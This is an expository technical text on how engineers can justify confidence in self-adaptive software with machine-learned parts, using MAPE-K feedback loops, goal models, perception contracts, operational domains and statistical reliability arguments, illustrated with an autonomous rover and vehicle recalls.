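# Assurance of self-adaptive software with learned components

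## Self-adaptive software, learned components and the assurance problem

Self-adaptive software changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs, so that it keeps meeting its requirements when conditions change. Common examples are a cloud service that rents extra servers as traffic grows and a drone that breaks off a mission when its battery runs low. For much of the field's history, people wrote every part of such systems by hand. Developers now use machine learning to train many of these parts on data, without writing down the rules the parts follow.

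This makes it hard to decide whether such a system is fit for use. Langford (2022) states in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that stakeholders need some level of confidence in safe behaviour in all contexts, including those that nobody evaluated at design time. A context here means the conditions under which the system operates at a given moment, such as the weather, the load, the state of the sensors and the other road users nearby. No developer can list every context, let alone test it, so the problem is to say what else would justify confidence.

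### Origins in autonomic computing

The field grew out of the difficulty of managing software in corporate data centres. In October 2001 IBM argued in a manifesto that software complexity was the main obstacle to further progress in computing. Applications ran to tens of millions of lines of code, and skilled people had to install, configure, tune and maintain them. IBM proposed autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, had introduced the idea that March. He named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention.

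In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) turned the idea into a research programme. They imagined an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five modules, runs its own tests, finds faulty output in three of them, reverts to the old version and works out from its logs which module caused the fault. They also warned of assurance problems that did not depend on machine learning. Testing would be hard because developers would be less able to anticipate the environment, and nobody could realistically build a test system as large and complex as the real one. Self-management would reduce human error in daily operation but magnify the consequences of any error people made in stating the goals.

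### The managed system and the managing system

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) defines a self-adaptive system by two principles. The external principle is that the system achieves its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention. The internal principle is that it has two distinct parts. The managed system does the work the software was built to do. The managing system is a feedback loop that monitors the managed system and its surroundings and adapts the managed system when necessary. In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), for instance, the managed system is a drone, and the managing system plans new missions and adjusts the drone's behaviour to complete them. Human operators can still take part, either inside the loop or as observers who step in when needed.

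The usual design for the managing system, MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge), also comes from Kephart and Chess. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021) describe its four functions in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*. The monitor collects data about the managed system and its environment and updates the knowledge. The analyser determines whether the system needs to adapt and, if so, compares the alternative configurations. The planner picks the best one and plans the steps to reach it, and the executor carries them out. MAPE-K is a reference model, so a real design may merge two of the functions or divide the work between them differently.

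A vehicle might find pedestrians and other obstacles with a camera and an object detector, a neural network that its developers trained mostly on images from clear weather. Langford works through a similar case, a 1:5-scale rover that drives around a construction site and records the progress of the work.

Before deployment, a tool adds simulated rain, dust and lens flare to a set of validation images and measures how far the detector's recall (the share of real objects it finds) falls. A fall of less than 5% counts as "little impact", at least 5% but less than 10% as "degraded", and 10% or more as "compromised". The developers then use these results to train a second neural network, a behaviour oracle, which takes the same camera image as the detector and predicts which of the three categories applies.

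Now the rover approaches a worker just as a dump truck leaves and throws up a cloud of dust.

- **Monitor.** The oracle's output changes from "little impact" to "degraded". The monitor writes the change into the shared knowledge, which also holds the requirements and a stock of adaptation tactics. A tactic is a predefined change together with the condition for its use and its expected effect.
- **Analyse.** The analyser checks the requirements against the new state. One of them applies only when detection is degraded: the rover must then stay at least 1.0 away from any object and drive no faster than 0.2, in the units of its path planner. (The normal rules allow distances of 0.5 or 0.8 and speeds of 0.4 or 0.3, depending on whether there is a pedestrian among the detected objects.) The current settings violate the stricter rule, so the analyser selects the tactic whose condition matches,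 a "cautious mode".
- **Plan.** The planner translates the tactic into concrete settings for this particular vehicle. A legged robot would need different ones.
- **Execute.** The executor applies the settings at a moment when the change is safe. The rover slows down and gives obstacles a wider berth.

When the dust clears, the oracle's output returns to "little impact" and the loop restores the previous settings. In a second scenario, sunlight reflected off a windscreen blinds the camera. The oracle's output changes to "compromised", and the matching tactic sets the maximum speed to zero until the glare is gone.

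The loop changes how the vehicle drives while the detector is poor at finding people in dust, but it does not improve the detector.

### Three places for a learned component

The rover contains two learned components, and a third could easily join them. Each position in the architecture creates its own assurance problem.

The object detector sits in the managed system. Casimiro, Romano and colleagues (2021) start from this case in *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems*. They point out that trained software can misbehave when its environment changes, so the system around it has to detect the problem and adapt. Nobody has a full specification of the function to be assured, only examples of right answers. Inspecting the network helps little because, as Langford explains, training adjusts the whole network towards the right final output, so developers have no direct control over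 what any one layer infers. A network can answer correctly on every test image for reasons that remain unclear. If a warning arrives in time, though, the managing system above the detector can compensate.

A learned component can also sit in the adaptation logic, the part of the managing system that analyses and plans. Gheibi and colleagues screened 6,709 papers on machine learning in self-adaptive systems and kept 109. Those studies mostly use learning to update adaptation rules and policies or to manage resources. The review separates the adaptation problem from the learning problem inside it. For a cloud service, the adaptation problem is to keep performance acceptable at the lowest cost while the workload varies, and the learning problem may be to predict the workload. For a sensor network with limits on packet loss and delay, a classifier may pick out the configurations likely to comply,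 so that only those go through a slow, full analysis. According to *Engineering Software Systems with Self-Adaptation and Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from KU Leuven, learning sometimes makes up the entire adaptation logic rather than supporting it.

A learned component in this position errs by taking a wrong action. The detector's mistakes give the vehicle a false picture of the road, whereas a mistaken planner reconfigures a system that may have been working well. The classifier for the sensor network could discard the only acceptable configuration before it is analysed. With reinforcement learning, where a program improves by acting and receiving feedback on the results, the problem starts even earlier, because the learner gathers its training data by changing its environment.

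The behaviour oracle sits in the monitor, which belongs to the managing system but deserves separate treatment because every later step depends on its output. If the oracle wrongly reports "little impact", the loop does nothing, and no alarm or log entry records the failure. The opposite error stops the vehicle unnecessarily, which is safer on a construction site than on a motorway. The oracle and the detector could also fail together, because they receive the same images and the training data of both may lack the same condition.

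A monitor may also get worse with time. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* discusses machines that adjust their help to a human operator's condition, and says evaluators should establish whether the monitoring can detect a decline in its own reliability. Sensors drop out, and predictions that once matched observed frequencies may stop doing so after the initial validation. A learned monitor therefore needs its own evidence, in addition to the evidence for the component it monitors.

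### Assurance and its neighbours

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) takes its definition of assurance from the IEEE glossary, which describes it as the planned and systematic actions that provide "adequate confidence that an item or product conforms to established technical requirements". In short, assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers often set out the argument in an assurance case, a structured document that links each claim to its evidence.

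Testing, verification and validation contribute to assurance, but people sometimes confuse them with it. Testing determines properties of a system by trying it out. According to *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, the results help to show whether the system satisfies its requirements entirely, partially or not at all. Verification checks the system against its specification, by formal proof where possible. Validation checks whether the developers are building the right product. None of these is sufficient for assurance, because even if a vehicle passes a thousand tests, somebody still has to argue that those tests are relevant to the roads where it will drive.

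Reliability is a property of the system itself, so a system can be reliable without anyone having grounds to believe it, or unreliable despite a persuasive case that it is reliable. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The detector on another of Langford's rovers found 94.8% of the humans and deer in 500 validation images, but the images all came from one controlled test environment, so the figure describes the detector's performance only under those conditions.

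Finally, trust is a human attitude. Kephart and Chess expected people to delegate more decisions to the technology as their trust in it grew. People can trust a system more or less than the evidence justifies, and the purpose of assurance is to align trust and evidence.

Langford uses robustness for the ability of learned components to process input that differs from their training data. Resilience (Langford writes "resiliency") is the ability of the whole system to adapt when a component cannot handle such input. A more robust detector would still find the worker in the dust, perhaps because its developers had added dusty images to the training set. A resilient vehicle slows down because its detector may miss the worker. Showing robustness requires measurements of the component under altered input, while showing resilience requires proof that the system detects the problem and responds well.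 Other authors define the terms differently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, list robustness among the properties of the adaptation process.

### Why approval before release is not enough

Most traditional assurance work happens before release. Engineers examine a fixed product, an authority approves it, and the approval holds until somebody changes the product. Self-adaptation undermines this because the software changes itself. Cheng and colleagues describe the managed system at any moment as a steady-state program suited to one set of conditions, which adaptation turns into a different program for different conditions. The requirements have to hold before, during and after that change. Those that apply during the change are easy to forget. For example, data must not disappear halfway through a reconfiguration, and a rover should not halt in the middle of a fast turn.

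A system with only ten independent on-off settings has 1,024 configurations and more than a million possible switches between them. Cheng and colleagues do see an advantage in moving part of the checking to run time, because many variables that are open during development have definite values once the system is running, which leaves far fewer possibilities to examine.

Adaptation also has side effects. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, gives the example of a service that adds providers to stay available, which raises its costs. Over many adaptations, such effects can accumulate until the system drifts from its other goals. An adaptation changes the system's surroundings too. When the vehicle brakes for dust, the traffic behind it has to react, and the vehicle's next decision starts from a situation its last one helped create.

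Learning undermines early approval in a different way. An examiner can read the algorithm in ordinary software, but for a learned component has only a mass of numerical weights and test results that sample its behaviour. The abstract of *MoDALAS*, the conference paper behind Langford's rover example, states that when training fails to capture some real-world phenomenon, the response to it is uncertain, so nobody can assure that the response is safe. According to *Filling the Gaps*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency observed in 2020 that traditional frameworks for development assurance "are not adapted to machine learning".

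*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) examines vehicles, drones and robots that now incorporate large general-purpose models. In these machines, information passes from sensors through learned perception to planning and back into physical action, and some of it can be lost or altered at every boundary. A strong benchmark result for one model therefore does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely. Even a formal proof about a model helps in practice only when somebody connects it to the requirements of the surrounding system. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to version the written assumptions about a learned component and update them as the model, its training data and its domain of use change.

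A self-adaptive system with learned components may operate in a configuration that differs from the one the authority approved. The evidence for its learned components also covers only some of the contexts in which it will operate.

### The argument for confidence

According to Langford, assurance must show that the system takes mitigating action and that its behaviour stays acceptable even where training coverage falls short. A fully stated argument for this needs six premises.

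1. The requirements define acceptable behaviour in a checkable form.
2. Evidence gathered before deployment shows that the system meets those requirements in the tested contexts.
3. The system can tell when it has left the tested contexts.
4. A countermeasure then keeps its behaviour acceptable.
5. Each adaptation decision preserves the requirements.
6. The evidence stays valid as learned components change.

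Therefore stakeholders may have reasonable confidence in the system's behaviour in all contexts.

For the vehicle, the first premise concerns rules such as the one that ties speed and distance to the state of the detector. The second rests on test results from clear weather and from the kinds of bad weather the developers tried. The behaviour oracle is responsible for the third, and the countermeasures in the fourth are cautious mode and the full stop. The fifth covers every switch into and out of those modes. The sixth applies when, for example, the developers retrain the detector on new images collected over a winter, but the oracle still predicts the failures of the old detector.

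The argument divides the contexts the vehicle can be in into those the tests cover and those they do not. Premise 2 handles the covered contexts. In the others, the system only has to detect that it has left the tested contexts and respond acceptably, so nobody has to list those contexts or show that the detector works in them. This is how a finite amount of testing could support a conclusion about all contexts. It requires both premises 3 and 4, since even a perfect fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. Premises 5 and 6 extend the conclusion over time, as the system changes itself and training changes its parts. Premise 1 defines "acceptable" for the other five.

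The argument is meant to establish reasonable confidence, not certainty, and it depends on all six premises being true. An assessor who is 95% sure of each premise and treats them as independent can be only about 74% sure that all six are true. If one were false, the system might still behave well, but the argument would no longer be a reason to expect it.

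## Stating expected behaviour so that it can be checked

The argument for confidence starts from checkable requirements that define acceptable behaviour. Developers of the vehicle with the camera already have many measurements, but most of them describe the object detector, while the people who share the road with the vehicle care whether it hits anyone.

### Detector scores and collisions

Suppose the developers set two targets: the detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians, and the vehicle must not hit anybody. On a clear day the detector beats its target by finding 99 of the 100 pedestrians the vehicle passes, but the vehicle hits the one it missed, who was crossing the road just ahead. On a foggy day the detector falls well short of its target, finding only 60 out of 100, but the other 40 are all on distant pavements and the vehicle hits nobody.

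Recall counts every missed object equally. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a score that weights each object by how necessary it was to notice it, multiplied by how severe a collision with it would be. A pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle counts heavily, while a car 50 metres behind that is driving the other way counts very little. The worst case counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one. An earlier score of this kind, from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), can reverse a ranking based on recall. Among four results for 3D detection and tracking, the one with the highest recall, 0.50, had a safety score of 0.47, while another with a recall of only 0.35 scored 0.58. Both scores require the true position of every object, which is available in a labelled dataset but not to a vehicle on the road. They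 also measure only perception, and whether a miss leads to a crash depends on what the controller does next.

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) includes the controller in the calculation. A car approaches a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the pavement if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. A confusion matrix represents the detector by giving the probability of each label for each true class. The controller acts as if every label were correct, so the probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of the labels that cause it. These moves form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. A probabilistic model checker uses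 the chain to compute how likely the car is to meet its requirements.

Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall is not always the best strategy. A detector that labels everything a pedestrian has perfect recall, but it makes the car stop beside empty pavements. However, their calculation treats the label at each time step as independent of earlier labels. A real detector that misses somebody in one image will often miss the same person in the next, so the true risk could be higher than the computed one.

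### From an objective to a rule

"No collision" is a poor rule to check during operation, because a monitor can only detect a violation after the collision has happened. Engineers therefore look for conditions that the system can measure earlier and that make a collision unlikely when all of them hold.

KAOS is a notation for expressing requirements as a goal model. Developers start from an objective and break it into subgoals until each one is small enough to assign to a single part of the system. A parent goal may need all of its subgoals or only one. For Langford's rover, the top goal is to navigate the environment. Below it are goals for sensing objects, planning a path around them and keeping enough braking power.

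Each lowest-level goal has a utility function that uses monitored values to compute whether the goal holds. In the simplest case, it returns 1 or 0. One of the rover's functions is `object_dist >= 0.8`, which sets a minimum distance from any object. Somebody has to link a name like `object_dist` by hand to a real quantity on the particular vehicle. If they pick the wrong quantity, the check will run on the wrong data without raising an error.

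KAOS also lets developers specify obstacles, which are events that threaten a goal, and attach further goals that resolve them. The rover's requirements cover the learned component in this way. One obstacle has the utility function `behavior_cat == 1`, which is true when the behaviour oracle predicts "degraded", and its resolution is the stricter rule on speed and distance. For category 2, "compromised", the resolution is the full stop. MoDALAS, the framework that runs the rover's feedback loop, joins all the utility functions into one logical expression. In that expression, these resolutions are if-then conditions that apply only while the prediction lasts.

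This expression requires only that the rover drive in a way that suits the predicted quality of detection, not that the detector find the worker in the dust. The requirement can therefore be checked without knowing who is really there, but a wrong prediction selects the wrong rule.

A utility function of this kind scores the system's current state. When actions have uncertain results, a requirement can instead set a minimum probability for a future outcome. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot on a grid that must visit three places in order. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips left or right with equal probability. The robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8, written P≥0.8[F at_k], where F means "eventually" and at_k means the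 robot is at place k. On the way to each place, it must also avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7. In the paper's worked example, the existing controller reaches 0.793 for one requirement with a threshold of 0.8, so the system rejects it and puts into service a newly generated controller that reaches 0.822.

The result is clear-cut, but it applies only to the model. If the real robot slipped slightly more often than the model assumes, the figure of 0.822 might no longer be right. A single run cannot refute the requirement either, since one collision is compatible with a 70% chance of avoiding collisions. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and 0.7 would be intolerably low on a road, even though it could be checked.

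Goal models can also be combined with probabilities. *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Solano, Caldas and colleagues, 2019) models a set of body sensors that must detect a medical emergency. Each task at the bottom of the goal model, such as reading blood oxygen, has a reliability, a cost and a frequency. These are left as variables because nobody knows their values in advance. Before deployment, a tool turns the model into formulae for the reliability and cost of the whole system. During operation, the feedback loop inserts the measured values and evaluates the formulae, which takes 0.02 seconds.

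### Goals that hold to a degree

If a requirement sets a strict threshold, a sensor reading just below it counts as a violation even when the cause is noise, and the system then adapts unnecessarily. Whittle and colleagues designed RELAX, a requirements language, for such cases. A developer can change "The system SHALL detect obstacles within 10 metres" to "AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE to 10 metres" for a slow-moving vehicle, which has more time to react. Detection at 8 metres then partly satisfies the requirement. The developer must also declare which property of the environment the requirement depends on, what the system can monitor and how the two relate. Requirements that must always hold keep the word SHALL.

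RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a goal can have any value from 0 (not satisfied) to 1 (fully satisfied). If a parent goal needs all its subgoals, its value is the lowest of theirs. If one subgoal is enough, its value is the highest of theirs. A threshold, such as 0.5, turns the result into a yes or no.

*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) distinguishes probabilistic relaxation, which limits how often a system may fail a requirement, from fuzzy relaxation, which grades how far it departs from the ideal. A fuzzy value of 0.8 is therefore a degree of satisfaction, not a probability. The difference matters for a rule about distance from pedestrians, because limiting only the frequency of failures would permit a rare near miss, however close, while a small shortfall could continue indefinitely if the rule limited only its degree.

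Langford's dissertation runs the same set of readings through a strict and a relaxed version of the rover's goal model. The rover is moving at 0.1, the nearest object is 3.0 away, and the detector reports one pedestrian and two cars. The oracle predicts category 0, "little impact". The two models differ only on the braking goals.

| Value | Reading | Target | Strict model | Relaxed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
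| Friction (newtons) | 1.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.799 |
| Tyre pressure (psi) | 31.9 | 32 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Whole goal model | | | 0 (violated) | 0.799 (accepted) |

The score for the relaxed friction goal falls from 1 at the target to 0 at 1.5, so a reading of 1.9 scores (1.9 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, apart from rounding. Tyre pressure may deviate by 2 in either direction, so a reading of 31.9 scores (31.9 − 30) / 2 = 0.95. (The dissertation gives the pressure target as 221 kilopascals, but the reading fits only the equivalent in pounds per square inch.) The lower score determines the result, and 0.799 is above the threshold of 0.5. The rover therefore carries on under the relaxed model, whereas under the strict model it would have to respond as if its brakes might fail, for example by calling a human supervisor.

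With the same readings and a prediction of "degraded", the rover would still comply, since it is already slow enough and far enough from everything. With a prediction of "compromised", it would immediately be in violation because its speed is not zero. The comparison shows that relaxation can prevent a needless alarm about brakes. It includes neither of these cases, so it provides no evidence about relaxing a requirement that depends on the detector.

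Relaxed goals can also hide real violations. With a threshold of 0.5, the fuzzy braking goal accepts any friction above 1.75 and any tyre pressure between 31 and 33, so it is equivalent to a strict rule with wider limits unless another part of the system uses the intermediate scores. The goal does not restrict how long the rover may stay near these limits. Only the lowest score counts, so poor friction combined with poor tyre pressure scores no worse than poor friction alone, although the rover would presumably brake worse.

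*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) makes two further objections to RELAX: a degree of satisfaction is vague, and stakeholders may not be happy with what the designers choose to relax. Developers can best answer these objections by relaxing only goals whose partial failure is harmless and having stakeholders approve the limits in advance. They could also cap how long or how often a goal may fall short, which would combine fuzzy and probabilistic relaxation.

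A checkable requirement can also be wrong. As printed in the dissertation, the rover's logical expression allows a distance of 0.5 and a speed of 0.4 when the detector reports a pedestrian, but requires 0.8 and 0.3 when it does not. The two conditions are probably swapped. The printed pseudocode for the friction goal returns 1 for any reading of at least 0.5, a quarter of the target, so it cannot be the code that produced the results above. Such mistakes are easy to make, and a feedback loop would enforce them just as it would the intended rules, so utility functions need their own reviews and tests.

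### What is a pedestrian?

The rover's rules about pedestrians depend on the detector's list of objects. If the detector misses a worker, the expression applies the rule for a scene without people. A better requirement would refer to the people who are really there, but this raises an old problem.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then verify it against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody has such a specification, which is a large part of why developers train detectors instead of programming them. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), argues that the training set cannot serve as the specification, because it covers only the examples in it, while a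 specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that, as a result, perception is not fully verifiable and tests of it remain incomplete.

One response is to specify whatever can be specified. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests that if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple filter can discard taller "pedestrians" as false detections. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) adds rules about time. For example, if the detector reports a pedestrian with a probability above 0.8, that probability must not fall below 0.7 during the next second. A monitor can check this without ground truth, and it would catch a detector whose reports flicker. However, a stretch of data with no confident detections satisfies the rule automatically,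 as happened with one of the paper's own examples, so the rule cannot expose a detector that finds nobody.

Another answer is to state the requirement for the vehicle instead of for its perception. Badithela and colleagues point out that "maintain a safe distance of 5 m from obstacles" is much easier to define than correct perception. The rover combines stereo cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so a distance rule can cover an object that the detector fails to classify. This works well for avoiding solid objects but helps less when the right behaviour depends on what the object is, as when a car has to stop for a person waiting on the pavement but not for a post.

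### Contracts for learned components

Even if nobody can specify the detector completely, engineers can write down what the rest of the vehicle needs from it and under what conditions. The conditions are the assumptions of a contract, and the needs are its guarantees. According to *ScenicProver* (2025), a run of the system satisfies a contract if the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do. A drive through fog therefore satisfies a contract that assumes clear weather, whatever the detector does. Such a contract is of no use in fog unless something monitors whether the weather is clear.

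Zheng and colleagues want contracts to also govern what a component passes on. The detector should supply more than the label "pedestrian". It should include its evidence, where and when the report is valid, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions in which the prediction should be reliable. When an assumption fails, it should report "unknown" or a degraded status so that the planner does not rely on the prediction as if it were certain.

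A perception contract goes further and connects the detector's errors to the vehicle's safety. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a list of permitted outputs for every true state of the vehicle, such as the real distance to the car in front. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance.** In every environment the contract covers, the actual output of the perception system is one of the permitted ones.
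- **Correctness.** If the controller acts on any permitted output, the vehicle remains within a set of safe states.

If a contract permits distance estimates to be wrong by up to 20%, an estimate of 30 metres could come from any true distance between 25 and 37.5 metres. The vehicle never knows the true distance, so Miao and colleagues calculate this range during operation and have the controller act on the riskiest distance in it, here 25 metres. They tested the method on simulated cruise control in various kinds of weather. It kept the vehicle safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation, and the corrected trips took only 2.8% longer on average.

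Miao and colleagues suspect that conformance failed in the other 12. Conformance is the weak point of the approach because engineers can prove correctness from a model of the vehicle and its controller, but have to test conformance on data. In this study, the team trained a neural network even for the backward step, from an estimate to the possible true states, and experts chose which environmental factors the contract would cover. A perception contract makes the assumption about the detector precise, but engineers still need evidence that it is true.

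That evidence can vary sharply with the weather. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore sets a separate guarantee for each situation, such as a clear day or a rainy night, and updates it as data comes in. The paper applies this method to a detector trained on a large set of road images, which found about 65% of the people both overall and on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 out of 22, though a single overall guarantee would still have specified 65%. The paper puts the expected recall in that fog at 25%, with high uncertainty because the sample is so small.

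Researchers seldom write such assumptions down. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers on software that controls physical machines and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee. Only 8.5% of the assumptions were about sensing and perception, compared with 53.8% about mathematical models, and few papers stated any assumption specific to neural networks. Some of the missing assumptions may be implicit in the models. But nobody can monitor an unstated assumption, and if it fails, the proof that depends on it no longer applies to the real machine.

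### Disagreement and change

So far, we have assumed that someone knows what the system should do, but people can quickly come to disagree about this. In the example of the car at the pavement, passengers dislike unnecessary stops and pedestrians dislike cars that fail to stop, yet one detector setting has to work for both.

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, distinguish hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics consists of laws and safety rules, which set fixed limits on the system. Soft ethics covers choices within those limits where several courses of action are defensible and people legitimately differ. In their example, a drone that monitors the environment has to obey airspace rules, but people can disagree about how much it may disturb wildlife or photograph a nearby village to get better data, and their views may change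 with the season. Autili and colleagues want the system to collect these preferences while it runs and to negotiate between them. At design time, developers would specify how the system takes in feedback, how it detects conflicts and how the hard limits restrict the outcome.

The proposal is a research agenda without experimental support. It concedes that some ethical preferences may have no clear criterion of satisfaction, in which case no utility function can capture them. An assessor could still check that the drone followed the agreed procedure and stayed inside the envelope. The vehicle's rules for preventing collisions belong to the envelope, so disagreement about comfort or punctuality need not affect them.

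The envelope can also change. *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues) reports on a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers and lists new regulations, customer needs and market rules as reasons goals change after deployment. Users may also discover what they value only through experience. One speaker proposed fixing a core of functions that every later change must preserve. Another argued that goals must be explicit and formal, so that a system can evaluate itself against them even after changes that no designer predicted.

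Langford's rover loads explicit goals at startup and keeps them fixed while it runs. The goals are easy to edit. A stricter distance rule, for example, means changing one number in a utility function, but the cautious mode has its own copy of that number. If the site manager raised the minimum distance in dust from 1.0 to 1.2 and nobody updated the copy, the loop would detect a violation, set the distance to 1.0 and find the goal still violated.

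## Tested contexts, deployed contexts and what testing can show

The evidence that developers gather before deployment covers only the contexts they tested, in the proportions they tested them. If only one test image in a thousand shows fog, a vehicle's test score does little to predict how well it will perform in a valley that is foggy on most autumn mornings.

### Five descriptions of where a system works

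| Term | Meaning | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | The mix of conditions that the training examples came from | City streets, nearly all in clear weather |
| Test set | The examples on which developers measured performance | 5,000 images of the same streets, 250 of them in rain |
| Operational design domain | The contexts in which developers declare the system fit to operate | City streets in clear weather, rain or light fog |
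| Operational profile | How often each kind of context and input occurs in real use | 90% clear, 9% rain, 1% fog |
| Contexts actually met | What a particular vehicle encounters on its trips | Rain on Monday, thick fog and a fallen tree on Tuesday |

The operational design domain specifies the conditions in which the system may operate, but not how often they occur. In the table, it permits light fog, although the test set has none, and thick fog, which it excludes, can still form halfway through a trip. The operational profile supplies the frequencies. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the profile as a probability density over all possible inputs. Reliability therefore depends on where and how people use the system, so a detector that is reliable in a desert city can be unreliable in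 a foggy port.

Test images often come from the same collection as the training images. A high score then shows that the network handles new images of a familiar kind. The proportions of the classes may also differ from those in real use, sometimes on purpose. Dong and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced data because they want the network to do well on every class, especially when they do not yet know the profile.

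### How tests and use come apart

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of software-controlled machines. It uses the common distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. Weather can involve both. Nobody can remove the variation in fog, but developers who have never tested the detector in fog also don't know how it performs there, which they could find out. Testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and only for conditions that somebody thinks to test or happens to meet.

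Rare conditions are the simplest case. Flooded roads are a known hazard, but a test fleet may drive for months without encountering one. In May 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, this could happen after the car had detected the water. The fault was in the car's response to the water, so a better detection score would not have revealed it.

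The detector cannot correctly classify a new kind of object. If its only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, it has to give a delivery robot one of these labels or ignore it, and further tests on these three classes will not expose the problem.

Other changes happen inside the vehicle. A scratched lens, for example, alters every image. Developers who have tested the detector with a clean lens in fog and a scratched lens in sunshine still do not know how it performs with a scratched lens in fog.

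Drift is slower. Khan and colleagues mention wear, falling battery charge and changes in payload, all of which widen the mismatch between a machine and its designers' model. The profile can also drift, for example when the operator adds night deliveries. The right answer to a given input can drift too, as when a city changes its bus lane markings.

Finally, the system's own adaptations can create contexts that nobody tested, as when cautious mode slows the vehicle and other drivers cut in at close range. In a more serious example, on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation is right, a manoeuvre to avoid another hazard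 took the cars into the construction zone.

### What failure-free hours prove

Suppose for now that test conditions match the conditions of use exactly. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3, since −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/T.

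To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, the vehicle needs about three million failure-free hours. One vehicle driving day and night would take 342 years to accumulate them, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure and that the software stays the same. The second assumption fails as soon as the developers retrain the detector.

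Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this reasoning in 1993 to aircraft software, for which a common target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by failure-free testing would take some 342,000 years. They considered two alternatives and rejected both. Reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as engineers remove bugs, still require far too much testing. The second alternative is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-100-million chance of both failing in the same hour, but only if their failures are independent. Showing independence at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies to the vehicle if its developers multiply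 the detector's miss rate by the behaviour oracle's, since both networks receive the same images.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year using Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence. An observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure should give the system only an even chance of surviving another T hours. So 1,000 hours without a failure is modest evidence about the next 1,000 hours and very weak evidence about the next million.

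### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually start with some evidence about the software, such as proofs that parts of it are correct or years of experience with a similar design. A Bayesian calculation can take account of this evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify that much detail, and the details can determine the result.

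Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires only a partial prior from the assessor, such as a 90% chance that the failure rate is at most one in ten million hours. Many complete priors are consistent with that statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so nobody can object that the assessor chose a convenient one.

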